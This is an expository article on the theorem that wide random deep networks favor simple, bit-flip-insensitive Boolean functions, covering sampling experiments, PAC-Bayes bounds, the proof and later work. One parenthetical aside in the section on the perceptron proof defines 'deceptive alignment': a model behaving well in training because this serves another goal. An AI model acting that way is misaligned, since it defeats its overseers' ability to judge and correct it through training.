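# De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd's theorem that random deep networks favor simple functions

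## Why the functions computed by random networks matter

Before training, a wide neural network with random weights tends to compute a function whose output stays the same when a few bits of its input change. De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2018), in *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*, proved this for networks that sort bit strings into two classes.

The theorem matters because it bears on why trained neural networks generalize, meaning that they give good answers on inputs they were not trained on. A network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through an activation function. The most common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match a set of examples. Modern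 networks usually have many more weights than there are examples, so countless weight settings match the examples, including some that give nonsense on any new input. Yet training usually ends at a setting that generalizes. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, still describe the reasons for this as unclear.

Classical learning theory explains generalization by limits on what a model can express. If a model too limited to fit noise fits the data, it must have found a real pattern. This explanation fails for deep networks. As Pakman and colleagues recall, Chiyuan Zhang and co-workers showed in 2017 that image-recognition networks can memorize entirely random labels, though the same kind of network generalizes well when the labels are real. Something other than limited capacity must explain why training finds solutions that generalize. One candidate is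 the training method, usually stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which reduces the error in many small steps. Another is the network itself. If functions that generalize well take up most of the space of weight settings that fit the data, almost any search method would tend to find one.

### Boolean functions and the prior

Boolean functions are convenient for studying this because we can count them. A Boolean function gives each string of $n$ bits one of two labels. There are $2^n$ strings and two possible labels for each, so there are $2^{2^n}$ functions. With $n = 7$, each function is a table of 128 zeros and ones, one for each string, and there are $2^{128}$ functions, or about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$.

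Picking one of these functions uniformly at random is the same as filling in the table with 128 coin tosses, which almost never produce a pattern. Fewer than $2^{100}$ descriptions are shorter than 100 bits, so the chance of drawing a function with such a description is below one in $2^{28}$, or about one in 270 million. Uniform choice fails as a way of learning for the same reason. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) considered a learner that sees the correct labels of 64 of the 128 strings and then picks uniformly among the $2^{64}$ functions that agree with them. It does no better than chance on the other 64 strings, because every labeling of those strings is equally likely.

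A learning method's inductive bias is whatever makes it choose one function over others that fit the data equally well. The uniform learner has none. To find out whether neural networks have such a bias before training, researchers look at random networks, whose weights are drawn from a fixed distribution such as a bell curve. The prior over functions gives each function $f$ the probability $P(f)$ that a random network computes it. Many weight settings produce the same function, so $P(f)$ measures how much of the space of weights produces $f$.

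Whether a network has a simplicity bias, meaning that it produces simple functions more often than complex ones, depends on the definition of "simple." The parity function, which indicates whether a string has an odd number of ones, is very simple by the standard of code length, since it takes one line to write. But flipping any single bit of the input changes its output, so it is as complex as a function can be by De Palma and colleagues' standard. Their result implies that wide random networks almost never compute it.

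### What sampling found

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, estimated the prior by sampling. Their network had seven inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU neurons each, and one output. They first checked that it could express almost all of the $2^{128}$ functions, so that any bias they found would not simply be due to functions the network couldn't express. Then they repeatedly drew random weights, recorded the resulting table of 128 outputs, and counted how often each table occurred.

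Some functions came up repeatedly, whereas under a uniform prior the chance of even one repeat in $10^8$ draws is less than one in $10^{22}$. When the team ranked functions by frequency, in samples of between $10^7$ and $10^{10}$ draws, the probability of a function was inversely proportional to its rank $r$. The curve $P(r) = 1/(r \ln 2^{128})$ fitted the data with no adjustable parameters. On this curve, the most common function has a probability of about 1 in 89, and the rarest is some 39 orders of magnitude less likely. This range is an extrapolation, since $10^{10}$ draws can reveal only about ten orders of magnitude.

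To see what kind of functions were common, the team measured their complexity. The natural measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes the function, but no algorithm can calculate it in general. They instead used Lempel-Ziv complexity, which comes from a file-compression method published in 1976. The method reads the table from left to right and cuts it into chunks, keeping a dictionary of them, so more repetitive tables produce fewer chunks. The complexity is the number of chunks, averaged over a forward and a backward reading, times $\log_2 128 = 7$. The two constant functions have the minimum complexity of 7.

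In a sample of $10^8$ draws, every high-probability function had low Lempel-Ziv complexity, and the highest probability found at each level of complexity fell roughly exponentially as complexity rose. The pattern held for other weight distributions and other measures of complexity, including the size of the smallest logical formula for the function and the share of inputs where flipping a single bit changes the label. That last measure is closely related to the property in De Palma and colleagues' theorem. Valle Pérez and colleagues also tested a network closer to practical size, a four-layer image-recognition network, by recording the labels it gave to 1,000 photographs under 250 random draws of the weights. More probable labelings were again simpler, by a measure similar to the bit-flip one.

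Random networks still compute complex functions regularly, even though any particular simple function is far more likely than any particular complex one. The number of functions with complexity $K$ grows roughly as $2^K$, which offsets the exponential fall in the probability of each one. In their 2023 study, Mingard and colleagues found that, for a network with a prior much like that of ReLU networks, the total probability was spread almost evenly over the levels of complexity. The few simple functions together therefore get a disproportionately large share of the probability.

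Sampling can show a bias without explaining where it comes from. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, managed a proof for a much simpler machine and a cruder measure of complexity. (The authors include Joar Skalse and Vladimir Mikulik, who in the same year co-wrote the paper that introduced the term "deceptive alignment", for a model that behaves well in training because this serves some other goal.) If a function gives the label 1 to a fraction $p$ of its inputs, its entropy is

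$$H = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

which is 0 for a constant function and 1 for an even split. The machine is a perceptron, a single neuron that outputs 1 when the weighted sum of its inputs is positive. The theorem concerns a perceptron with no added constant and with positive and negative weights equally likely. The number of inputs that it labels 1 is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to $2^n - 1$. The idea of the proof is to fix the sizes of the weights and vary only their signs. There are $2^n$ equally likely patterns of signs, and each one gives a different number of 1s.

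For $n = 7$, the function that labels everything 0 therefore has a probability of 1 in 128, whereas coin tosses would produce it with a probability of 1 in $2^{128}$. The seven functions that label exactly one input 1 have a combined probability of 1 in 128. The functions with an even split have the same combined probability, but there are far more of them. The paper also proves that, for infinitely wide networks without added constants, each extra ReLU layer lowers the average entropy or leaves it unchanged. However, entropy is only a rough measure of simplicity. A function that copies its last input bit has the table 0101…, which has the maximum entropy, although few functions are simpler. This function and its six counterparts for the other input bits were the most common of the perceptron's evenly split functions, so the bias involves more than entropy.

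### The bound from algorithmic information theory

Valle Pérez and colleagues expected their result because of a general bound that Kamaludin Dingle, Camargo and Louis had derived earlier in 2018:

$$P(f) \le 2^{-a\tilde{K}(f) + b}.$$

Here $\tilde{K}(f)$ is a computable stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, such as the Lempel-Ziv measure, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the network but not on $f$.

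The reasoning is clearest with the true Kolmogorov complexity $K(f)$. A short program for $f$ can begin with a description of the network and the distribution of its weights, from which a computer could in principle work out the probability of every function. The program can then assign each function a code word, with shorter words for more probable functions, as Morse code does for common letters, and identify $f$ by its word. A standard result in coding theory guarantees that $f$ can have a word of about $\log_2 (1/P(f))$ bits. If the description of the network takes $c$ bits, then $K(f) \le \log_2(1/P(f)) + c$, which rearranges to $P(f) \le 2^{-K(f)+c}$. A probable function must therefore be simple, because a short code word is enough to identify it once the network has been described.

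This bound is only an upper limit, so a simple function may still be very improbable, as parity is. The uniform prior also satisfies the bound, since it gives every function the probability $2^{-128}$ and no function takes much more than 128 bits to describe. The bound therefore cannot show that networks are biased, as Mingard and colleagues acknowledge in their 2019 paper. It implies only that any strong bias must favor simple functions.

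Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, raised a more basic objection in *Simplicity arguments*. In the summary of the result he discusses, the bound seemed "fairly vacuous" because the coding argument works for any distribution over weights. On this reading, a function counts as simple because it is probable, since being probable is what gives it a short code, so the bound is not a discovery that simple functions are probable. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, makes the underlying point more generally. Every probability distribution corresponds to some way of measuring description length, so simplicity is relative to a choice of description method, just as high probability is relative to a distribution.

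The objection is mostly right, but it leaves out the constant $c$. For an arbitrary distribution over functions, describing the distribution could take more bits than describing any function in it, which would make the bound vacuous. A neural network has a short description whose length grows slowly with $n$, while the table of outputs doubles in length with each added input. The bound is therefore informative for large $n$, but almost vacuous at $n = 7$. A full table then takes 128 bits, the space of sixteen characters of text, and no ordinary programming language can describe a network and its weights that briefly.

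This makes the sampling experiment more interesting than the theory that inspired it. Lempel-Ziv complexity is defined without reference to neural networks, and at this size the coding argument did not force probability to fall as complexity rose, so the experiment could have come out otherwise. Carlsmith grants this and calls the measured results "more substantive and interesting". The measure does depend on the order of the inputs, but Valle Pérez and colleagues judged the effect negligible for simple orderings, and several of their other measures do not depend on the order.

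### How a prior yields a guarantee

A bias towards simple functions helps only if the function to be learned is simple. On truly random target functions, Valle Pérez and colleagues' trained network did no better than uniform guessing, and sometimes did worse. They expect real-world problems to have enough structure for the bias to help. This is plausible, but it is an assumption about the world rather than networks. According to *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026), the final step in explanations of this kind is to show that the bias is a good one.

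PAC-Bayesian bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") make the match between prior and problem precise. One fixes a prior over functions before seeing any data. Let $P(U)$ be the total prior probability of all the functions that fit the $m$ training examples, or in other words the chance that a random network would fit them by luck. For a learner that picks among those functions in proportion to their prior probability, the expected error rate $\epsilon$ on new inputs satisfies

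$$-\ln(1-\epsilon) \le \frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(U)} + \ln\frac{2m}{\delta}}{m-1}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of training set. The larger $P(U)$ is, the lower the ceiling on the error. Any prior gives a valid bound, as *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) explains, and a badly chosen one merely gives a loose bound. With 10,000 examples and a uniform prior, $P(U)$ is $2^{-10{,}000}$ and the ceiling comes out just above 50%, which is the error rate of coin tossing. The prior of a random network is a natural alternative. It does not depend on the training data, as the theorem requires, and it describes the state from which training starts. If real problems are simple, it also puts far more probability on functions that fit them.

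Valle Pérez and colleagues tried this on image sets reduced to two classes. For handwritten digits, the upper bound on one network's error was 13.4%, and its true error was 2.3%. For small color photographs, the bound was 48.5% and the true error was 32.0%. Both bounds are loose, but the one for digits is well below chance, and the bounds rose and fell with the true errors. The bounds depend on approximations for $P(U)$ and on the assumption that SGD picks functions roughly as the idealized learner does.

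Pakman and colleagues illustrate the logic with a naive learner that draws random weights until the network fits the data. If each draw succeeds with probability $p$, the learner needs about $1/p$ draws, so it has in effect searched a list of $1/p$ functions. The length of that list, rather than the number of weights, governs how well the learner generalizes.

All of this gave researchers a reason to want an exact description of the prior. In 2018 they had counts from small networks and a bound that assumes the bias it describes. De Palma and colleagues wrote that "a rigorous proof of this bias is still lacking". Nobody had shown that a typical random deep network with long inputs computes a simple function, with simplicity defined independently of the function's probability.

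## What the theorem proves and how the proof works

De Palma and colleagues proved that changing the label a wide random network gives to an $n$-bit string takes at least about $\sqrt{n/\ln n}$ bit flips, even when the most effective bits are chosen. If the bits are flipped at random, the number of flips needed is proportional to $n$. Both results rely on the fact that wide networks give almost the same output for inputs that differ in only a few bits.

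### From random weights to correlated outputs

Each input bit is written as $-1$ or $1$, so every input vector $x$ has the same squared length, $\|x\|^2 = n$. The weights are drawn from bell curves centered on zero, with a variance inversely proportional to the number of inputs to the layer. The biases, which are added constants, are drawn from another bell curve. The network's output $\phi(x)$ is a single number, and its sign is the label.

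A neuron beyond the first layer adds up one random contribution from each neuron in the layer before it. With very many contributions, the central limit theorem makes the sum Gaussian, meaning that it follows a bell curve. The outputs at two inputs $x$ and $y$ are jointly Gaussian for the same reason. Both have mean zero and the same variance $Q$, so only their correlation remains to be found, and it depends only on how many bits differ:

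$$\text{correlation of } \phi(x) \text{ and } \phi(y) = F\!\left(\frac{x\cdot y}{n}\right) = F\!\left(1 - \frac{2h}{n}\right).$$

Here $h$ is the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which $x$ and $y$ differ. The details of the architecture enter only through $F$.

For ReLU networks one can compute $F$ layer by layer. Without biases, the first set of weights leaves the correlation at $t = x\cdot y/n$. Each ReLU layer then replaces a correlation $t$ by

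$$\Psi(t) = \frac{\sqrt{1-t^2} + (\pi - \arccos t)\,t}{\pi},$$

which is never smaller than $t$. Two strings that differ in half their bits start at a correlation of 0. One hidden layer raises this to 0.32 and a second to 0.49. Nearly identical strings gain almost nothing, because $\Psi$ has slope 1 at $t = 1$. Close to 1, the result is

$$F(t) \approx 1 - F'(1)\,(1-t), \qquad 0 < F'(1) \le 1.$$

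The slope $F'(1)$ is the rate at which outputs lose their correlation as inputs move apart. It equals 1 in a network without biases. Biases contribute the same amount for every input, so they reduce the slope below 1.

### The nearest string with the other label

Theorem 1 is about an input's boundary distance, the Hamming distance to the nearest string with the other label. The proof is a counting argument. Suppose a fixed input $x$ has output $\phi(x) = z\sqrt{Q}$ with $z > 0$, so that the output lies $z$ standard deviations above zero. The expected number of strings at distance $h$ from $x$ with a negative output is the number of strings at that distance, $\binom{n}{h}$, times the probability that a given one has a negative output.

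Take the chance first. Once $\phi(x)$ is known, $\phi(y)$ is Gaussian with a mean just below $\phi(x)$ and a variance of about $4F'(1)\,Qh/n$. To be negative, it has to fall about $\frac{z}{2}\sqrt{n/(F'(1)h)}$ standard deviations below its mean. The probability of landing $u$ standard deviations out is roughly $e^{-u^2/2}$, so

$$\ln P \approx -\frac{z^2 n}{8F'(1)\,h}.$$

As for the number of strings, when $h$ is around $\sqrt{n}$ its logarithm is about $h\ln(n/h) \approx \frac{1}{2}h\ln n$. Moving outward, there are more strings to try and each is more likely to have the other label. The two terms cancel at

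$$h^* = \frac{z}{2\sqrt{F'(1)}}\sqrt{\frac{n}{\ln n}}.$$

At any fixed fraction of $h^*$ below 1, the expected number of strings with the other label goes to zero as $n$ grows. Beyond $h^*$ it goes to infinity. Since the average of $|z|$ is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, the average of $h^*$ over random networks is

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{F'(1)}}\,\sqrt{\frac{n}{\ln n}}, \qquad c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.399.$$

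Because $F'(1)$ is at most 1 for ReLU, this average is at least $c\sqrt{n/\ln n}$. For a black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels, $n = 784$ and this lower bound is about 4.33.

This argument proves a lower bound on the distance to the boundary, but not a matching upper bound. The probability that at least one such string exists can't exceed the expected number of them, so if the expected number goes to zero, that probability does too. The estimate is smaller still at shorter distances, so the lower bound follows. An expected number that goes to infinity, however, doesn't show that most networks have such a string. If the count is zero in 99 networks out of 100 and a trillion in the last one, the average is still ten billion. This is a real concern here because neighboring strings have highly correlated outputs, so their labels tend to change together. The standard remedy is to bound the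 variance of the count as well. De Palma and colleagues don't do this, though they describe $h^*$ as the approximate distance itself. The lower bound is still enough to support a claim of simplicity.

For inputs that vary continuously, Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021) showed in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* that a small change is enough to flip the sign of the output. In random ReLU networks of fixed depth, changing the input by about $1/\sqrt{n}$ of its length, in the direction that changes the output fastest, flips the sign with high probability. They prove this by showing that the network is almost linear in a large region around the input. They treat the result as a weakness of random networks, and the bit-string theorem can be read the same way. For the image above, 4.33 pixels are about half a percent of the total, and this share shrinks as $n$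 grows.

### Random flips

Theorem 2 concerns flipping random bits of $x$ one at a time, without repeats, until the label changes. The expected number of flips is at least $t_0 n$, where $t_0 > 0$ is a constant that depends only on $F$.

The outputs after $i$ and $j$ flips have correlation $F(1 - 2|i-j|/n)$. If we measure progress by the fraction $s = i/n$ of bits flipped, $n$ drops out of this formula. For every $n$, the outputs along the path are samples from the same kind of random curve on the interval from 0 to 1. By a theorem of Kolmogorov's, the curve is continuous if its changes over short stretches are small enough on average, and the approximation for $F$ near 1 shows that they are. A continuous curve that starts away from zero takes some time to reach it, so the average of that time, $t_0$, is positive.

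This argument gives no value for $t_0$, but De Palma and colleagues estimated one heuristically. Each flip changes the output by a random amount with variance $4QF'(1)/n$. If the changes were independent, their total variance would equal the output's variance after $n/(4F'(1))$ flips, which is at least $n/4$.

In a uniformly random function, by contrast, each neighbor of $x$ has the other label with probability one half. The boundary distance is therefore almost always 1, and flipping random bits changes the label after two flips on average.

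### Simulations

The experiments used networks with two hidden layers of $n$ ReLU neurons each and no biases. Each data point is an average over 1,000 random networks, each tested at one random string. To find the boundary, the team repeatedly flipped whichever bit moved the output furthest toward zero. They checked this greedy search against an exhaustive one on small networks. The average distance to the boundary grew as $0.405\sqrt{n/\ln n}$, and the theory predicts a prefactor of $1/\sqrt{2\pi} \approx 0.399$. Flipping bits at random took about $0.33n$ flips to reach the boundary. At $n = 784$, these formulas give about 260 flips at random and four or five with the greedy search.

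The search found strings with the other label at about the predicted distance, so the close match of the first prefactor also suggests that the unproved half of Theorem 1 is true.

For short strings the effect is modest. At $n = 50$, exhaustive search found that 45.4% of inputs had a differently labeled neighbor one flip away. At $n = 150$ the share was 29.1%. The theory predicts roughly this pattern, because $h^*$ is proportional to $|z|$ and outputs near zero are common. At $n = 50$, the formula puts $h^*$ at 1 or less for 42% of inputs. "Insensitive to large changes" therefore describes the average long string, but a minority of inputs always lie right next to the boundary.

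### A single neuron does as well

Little of this depends on depth, as a random linear classifier shows. Its output is $\sum_i w_i x_i$, where the $n$ weights are independent Gaussians with variance $1/n$. The correlation between the outputs at $x$ and $y$ is exactly $x\cdot y/n$, so $F(t) = t$ and $F'(1) = 1$. Theorem 1 therefore gives the same leading-order boundary distance as for a deep ReLU network without biases.

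We can confirm this by hand. Flipping bit $i$ changes the output by $-2w_ix_i$, so the fastest way to bring a positive output to zero is to flip the bits with the largest $w_ix_i$. Among $n$ Gaussian numbers, the top $\sqrt{n}$ or so lie about $\sqrt{\ln n}$ standard deviations above the mean. Each of these flips lowers the output by about $2\sqrt{\ln n/n}$, so an output of $z$ reaches zero after about $\frac{z}{2}\sqrt{n/\ln n}$ flips. This is again $h^*$, and here it is the actual distance because the calculation identifies which bits to flip.

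The linear case also explains the constant in Theorem 2. As random flips accumulate, the output of a linear classifier follows a version of Brownian motion. The fraction $s$ of bits flipped before the label changes has the limiting density $\frac{2}{\pi}\sqrt{(1-s)/s}$, whose mean is 1/4. ReLU networks have $F(t) \ge t$, so their outputs along the path are at least as correlated as those of the linear classifier. By Slepian's inequality, a standard comparison result for Gaussian variables, higher correlations can only delay the first change of sign. So $n/4$ is a true lower bound on the mean number of flips for infinitely wide ReLU networks, and two hidden layers raise that mean to $0.33n$ in simulations.

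Depth thus does not improve the bound in Theorem 1. A single random neuron already meets it, so something else must explain why deep networks generalize better than linear classifiers. With other activation functions, depth can even shrink the boundary distance. For tanh, an S-shaped function, some choices of the weight and bias variances make $F'(1)$ grow exponentially with the number of layers. The distance still scales as $\sqrt{n/\ln n}$, but the prefactor can become exponentially small.

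### Which kind of simplicity

De Palma and colleagues proved that random deep networks are insensitive to changes in the input. One common measure of this is average sensitivity, the expected number of single-bit flips that change the label at a random input. For a wide ReLU network without biases, it is about $\frac{2}{\pi}\sqrt{n}$. The table compares such a network with four other functions at $n = 784$. The network's figures come from the formulas above and the simulated flip rate.

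| Function | Short program? | Average sensitivity | Average boundary distance | Random flips to change the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | yes | 784 | 1 | 1 |
| Uniformly random function | no | 392 | 1 | 2 |
| Copy one input bit | yes | 1 | 1 | about 390 |
| Majority vote | yes | about 22 | about 12 | about 200 |
| Typical random ReLU network | – | about 18 | about 4.3 | about 260 |

A function with a short program can still have a low probability. Parity has a short program, but De Palma and colleagues conclude that its probability is exponentially small in $n$. They interpret the earlier Lempel-Ziv experiments the same way, saying that random networks produce functions with compressible tables, but that many functions with compressible tables almost never appear.

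Araya, Datres and Kutyniok (2025), in *Random Spiking Neural Networks are Stable and Spectrally Simple*, relate this notion of simplicity to a standard one in the mathematics of Boolean functions. Any Boolean function is a weighted sum of parities, each taken over some subset of the bits. If random noise in the input rarely changes a function's label, most of the weight must lie on small subsets, which correspond to low frequencies. Parity over all $n$ bits has the highest frequency. By contrast, slight noise rarely changes the outcome of a weighted majority vote, whatever the weights, as Jonasson, Steif and Zetterqvist (2023) recall in *Noise Sensitivity and Stability of Deep Neural Networks for Binary Classification*.

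Measures of insensitivity can disagree about a function that copies one input bit. Its average sensitivity is only 1, and random flips take a long time to hit the bit that matters, but every input is one flip from an input with a different label. By the standard of Theorem 1, the function is therefore no simpler than parity. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues proved a result with the same consequence for transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026). In their main setting, a randomly initialized transformer almost surely has many long inputs at which no single flip changes the label, which rules out both parity and copying the first bit.

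De Palma and colleagues also remark that all classifiers with their property have low Kolmogorov complexity. Taken literally, this is false. One counterexample is a majority vote on strings of even length, with arbitrary labels for the tied strings, those with exactly $n/2$ ones. A typical string is about $0.4\sqrt{n}$ flips from a tie, so it is far from the boundary however the ties are labeled. But for $n = 20$, 184,756 of the 1,048,576 strings are tied. An arbitrary labeling takes one bit per tied string, so most of these functions have no description much shorter than 184,756 bits.

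The remark does hold relative to the size of the full table, $2^n$. The share of tied strings falls as $\sqrt{2/(\pi n)}$, and a similar argument applies to any function with the property. To describe such a function, one can record the labels of a sparse, evenly spread set of strings, give every other string the label of a recorded neighbor, and list the exceptions. If most inputs have the same label as all their neighbors, exceptions are rare and the description takes up a vanishing share of $2^n$ bits, though it can still be astronomically long. The example shows only that insensitivity does not rule out functions with such long descriptions, not that random networks compute them. A theorem about insensitivity therefore gives no direct support to arguments that need short programs.

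### Reception and a later extension

The NeurIPS meta-review of De Palma and colleagues' paper called it "a significant theoretical advance". One referee initially leaned toward rejection but moved to a weak acceptance after the authors replied. The referee had objected, among other things, that real networks may approach the Gaussian limit slowly and have heavier tails. This matters for Theorem 1 because its proof multiplies a huge number of strings by a tiny tail probability, and the central limit theorem is least accurate in the tails. The simulations reduce this concern for networks whose width equals the input length, but they don't prove the result at finite width.

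Berchenko (2024), in *Simplicity Bias in Overparameterized Machine Learning*, still listed the theorem among "preliminary results" and wrote that a rigorous proof of the bias was lacking. That is too harsh on the lower bound, which is rigorous for infinitely wide networks. It is fairer as a criticism of the abstract, where De Palma and colleagues claim to "settle the conjecture" that random networks favor simple functions. Valle Pérez and colleagues had framed that conjecture in terms of compressibility, and neither theorem implies a bound on $P(f)$ in those terms.

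De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd later extended the lower bound to continuous inputs and most common architectures, including convolutional networks, in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks* (2021). They replaced the count of strings with general inequalities for the maximum of a Gaussian process. With high probability, changing the label takes a perturbation of at least about $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the input's size, up to logarithmic factors. The more general bound has much weaker constants, which they acknowledge are not sharp. For a fully connected network with $n = 784$, it guarantees with 50% confidence that no boundary lies within a total change of 0.14, summed over all coordinates, which is much smaller than the change of 2 from flipping one bit from $-1$ to $1$. In experiments on random networks, the predicted scaling appeared from about 100 input dimensions upward.

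## Whether the bias holds in other networks and after training

Untrained ReLU networks have a strong bias towards simple functions, but some networks with other activation functions have almost none. Training can also produce functions that the prior alone would not predict. Both facts limit how far the theorem can explain generalization.

### Other untrained networks

Yang and Salman (2019), in *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks*, repeated Valle Pérez and colleagues' sampling experiment on a smaller scale, with 10,000 random networks of each type. ReLU networks again favored a few functions, and one function made up more than 10% of the sample. When Yang and Salman replaced ReLU with erf, an S-shaped activation function similar to tanh, repeated functions became rarer as the variance of the weights increased, until no function came up twice.

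To explain this, they treated the outputs of infinitely wide networks as weighted sums of parities and calculated how much of the variance comes from parities over zero bits, one bit, two bits and so on. In a ReLU network with two hidden layers and sizable biases, more than 80% came from the parity over zero bits, which is a constant. Much of this network's simplicity is therefore a tendency to give every input the same label. In erf networks without biases, most of the variance came from single bits, and larger weights spread it more evenly. With 32 layers and large weights, every parity over an odd number of bits contributed equally. A random network of this kind is equally likely to compute any of the $2^{64}$ functions whose label always changes when all seven bits flip, so it has no simplicity bias beyond that symmetry.

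This is compatible with De Palma and colleagues' theorems, which concern long strings at a fixed depth and in which the prefactor for S-shaped functions can shrink exponentially with depth. Yang and Salman also proved that, for any activation function, a parity over $k+2$ bits never contributes more than a parity over $k$ bits, though it can contribute as much, as it does in the 32-layer network.

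In *Neural Redshift* (2024), Teney, Hartmann and colleagues looked for the parts of a network that produce the bias. They gave random weights to networks of many designs, evaluated each network on a grid of points, and measured the complexity of the resulting pattern by its frequencies, by the order of the polynomials that approximate it, and by Lempel-Ziv compression. These measures largely agreed. Nearly all random ReLU networks had low complexity, whatever their depth and weight size. With tanh, sine or Gaussian activation functions, complexity rose steeply with depth and weight size.

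Residual connections and layer normalization, two common components, lowered complexity. Residual connections add a layer's input to its output, so signals can bypass the activation function. Layer normalization rescales the signals in each layer, which cancels the effect of large weights. Multiplying signals together, as transformers' attention layers do, raised complexity. Width made no difference. Teney and colleagues suggest that components such as ReLU became popular because their bias suits real-world data. If so, the simplicity bias is a property of the designs people kept rather than of neural networks in general.

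The same components mattered in GPT-2, an early language model, when its weights were random. Starting from one random token, the untrained model generated fairly compressible sequences of 100 tokens, and replacing its activation function with tanh or sine made the sequences less compressible. However, the compressibility of generated text is a different property from insensitivity to bit flips.

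### Weakening the bias

If the simplicity bias helps networks generalize, weakening it should make them generalize worse. Mingard, Rees and colleagues tested this on functions of seven bits in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, the 2025 journal version of their earlier study. They used ten-layer tanh networks because the scale of the random weights controls the bias in these networks but hardly affects it in ReLU networks. At a scale of 1, the prior resembles that of a ReLU network, while at a scale of 8 the network is in a chaotic regime, where small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. At each scale, they trained networks from 1,000 random starting points to fit 64 of the 128 input strings, then tested them on the other 64.

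On simple target functions, the chaotic networks made significantly more errors than the networks with the stronger bias. The chaotic networks usually learned functions more complex than the target, while the others usually learned simpler ones. Both did poorly on very complex targets. Larger weight scales and greater depth also raised the error on the standard image sets MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small color photographs).

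The chaotic networks still had a considerable bias toward simple functions. Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions were about $10^{25}$ times as probable as the average function. Unlike the bias of ReLU networks, this was too weak to offset the far greater number of complex functions, so most of the total probability lay on complex ones. A sample with no repeated functions is weak evidence against such a bias. The average function has a probability of about $3 \times 10^{-39}$, so even the simplest ones would have a probability of only about $3 \times 10^{-14}$, and a sample of 10,000 networks would almost certainly miss them.

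The weight scale affects training as well as the prior, since it determines where training starts and how much each step changes the output. But by combining the prior with the data, Mingard and colleagues could approximately predict the complexity of the functions learned in training, without modeling the training process. This suggests that the prior caused most of the difference.

A bias towards simplicity can also do harm. Teney and colleagues trained networks to add up a list of integers and report whether the sum's remainder after division by $M$ was at most $M/2$. The smaller $M$ is, the faster the label alternates as the sum grows. A ReLU network fit the training data for $M = 10$, 7 and 4, but it generalized only for $M = 10$. Some networks with other activation functions generalized in all three cases, once the team tuned the size of the signals entering each activation function.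 In another test, either a digit or the colored band beside it was enough to predict the label, and the networks with the lowest initial complexity relied on the color.

Teney and colleagues also took an architecture biased towards simple functions and started training from weights that compute a complex one. Training still didn't produce complex solutions. They conclude that the architecture shapes both the untrained function and the trained one, rather than the untrained function shaping the trained one.

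Trained transformers may have an especially strong bias. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, found that they handled noisy labels better than plain fully connected networks did, but had more trouble learning parities over many bits. The two kinds of network also differed in size and training settings, so architecture may not explain the whole difference.

### Boundary distance after training

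De Palma and colleagues checked whether networks still favor simple functions, by their own measure, after training. They trained 400 networks with the same design as in their simulations to tell whether an MNIST digit is odd or even. They reduced each image to 784 black or white pixels. On average, the networks classified 98.8% of the test images correctly.

For random strings, the average distance to the boundary stayed close to the 4.33 flips predicted for untrained networks, but for images it was much larger. In an analysis of 20 networks, correctly classified test images were on average 10.47 flips from the boundary, and misclassified ones were 2.30 flips away. For training images, the averages were 10.61 and 1.42.

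We can infer little about generalization from the result for random strings. These strings look like static, and they make up nearly all of the $2^{784}$ possible inputs. A network trained on digits isn't trained to treat them in any particular way, and nobody needs it to label them correctly.

The gap between 10.47 and 2.30 shows that boundary distance can flag the images a network is likely to get wrong. De Palma and colleagues also say that the distance correlates with how well networks generalize, but they compared images within the same networks. To show that correlation, they would have to compare networks that fit the training data equally well but differ in test accuracy. A simpler explanation for the gap is that an ambiguous digit tends to produce an output near zero, which makes an error more likely. An output near zero also puts the image near the boundary, since the distance grew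 in proportion to the size of the output even after training.

Training can also destroy the property. De Palma and colleagues give the example of a network that learns to output the last bit of its input string, which puts every input one bit flip from the classification boundary. For noisy real-world tasks, they expect larger distances because networks with large boundary distances have much higher prior probability. This assumes that training tends to find functions with high prior probability.

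### Whether SGD samples from the prior

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost* (2021), Mingard, Valle-Pérez, Skalse and Louis tested that assumption by comparing two probabilities for each function $f$ that fits a training set $S$. The first is the probability that a random network computes $f$, given that it fits the training set:

$$P_B(f \mid S) = \frac{P(f)}{P(U)},$$

where $P(U)$ is again the total prior probability of all the functions that fit. The second, $P_{\text{SGD}}(f \mid S)$, is the probability that SGD, starting from random weights, arrives at $f$ when it first fits the training set. If the two are equal, training adds nothing to the prior except the requirement to fit the data.

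Mingard's doctoral thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (2025), summarizes the main experiment. The team trained wide ReLU networks on 10,000 MNIST images sorted into two classes, and identified each function by the labels it gave to 100 test images. They approximated $P_B$ with infinitely wide networks, which have the same Gaussian outputs as in De Palma and colleagues' proofs. Of the $2^{100}$ possible labelings of the test images, a single one, with one error, accounted for about half of each probability. The two probabilities were strongly correlated across labelings, and the average error rates were 1.61% and 1.88%.

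On this task, then, the prior and the data together nearly determined what SGD found, though the details of training still had some effect. With Adam, a variant of SGD, a larger batch of examples per step raised the average error from 2.20% to 2.67%.

According to Mingard, the match requires the weights in all but the last layer to stay close to their starting values, as they do in very wide networks with standard settings. In other networks, training changes what the earlier layers respond to, which is called feature learning. Mingard compared the two probabilities again for a convolutional network, a type designed for images, on CIFAR-10. The Bayesian version got two of the test images wrong about 75% of the time, and the trained network about 5% of the time. Mingard concludes that the prior is "not sufficient to understand generalisation".

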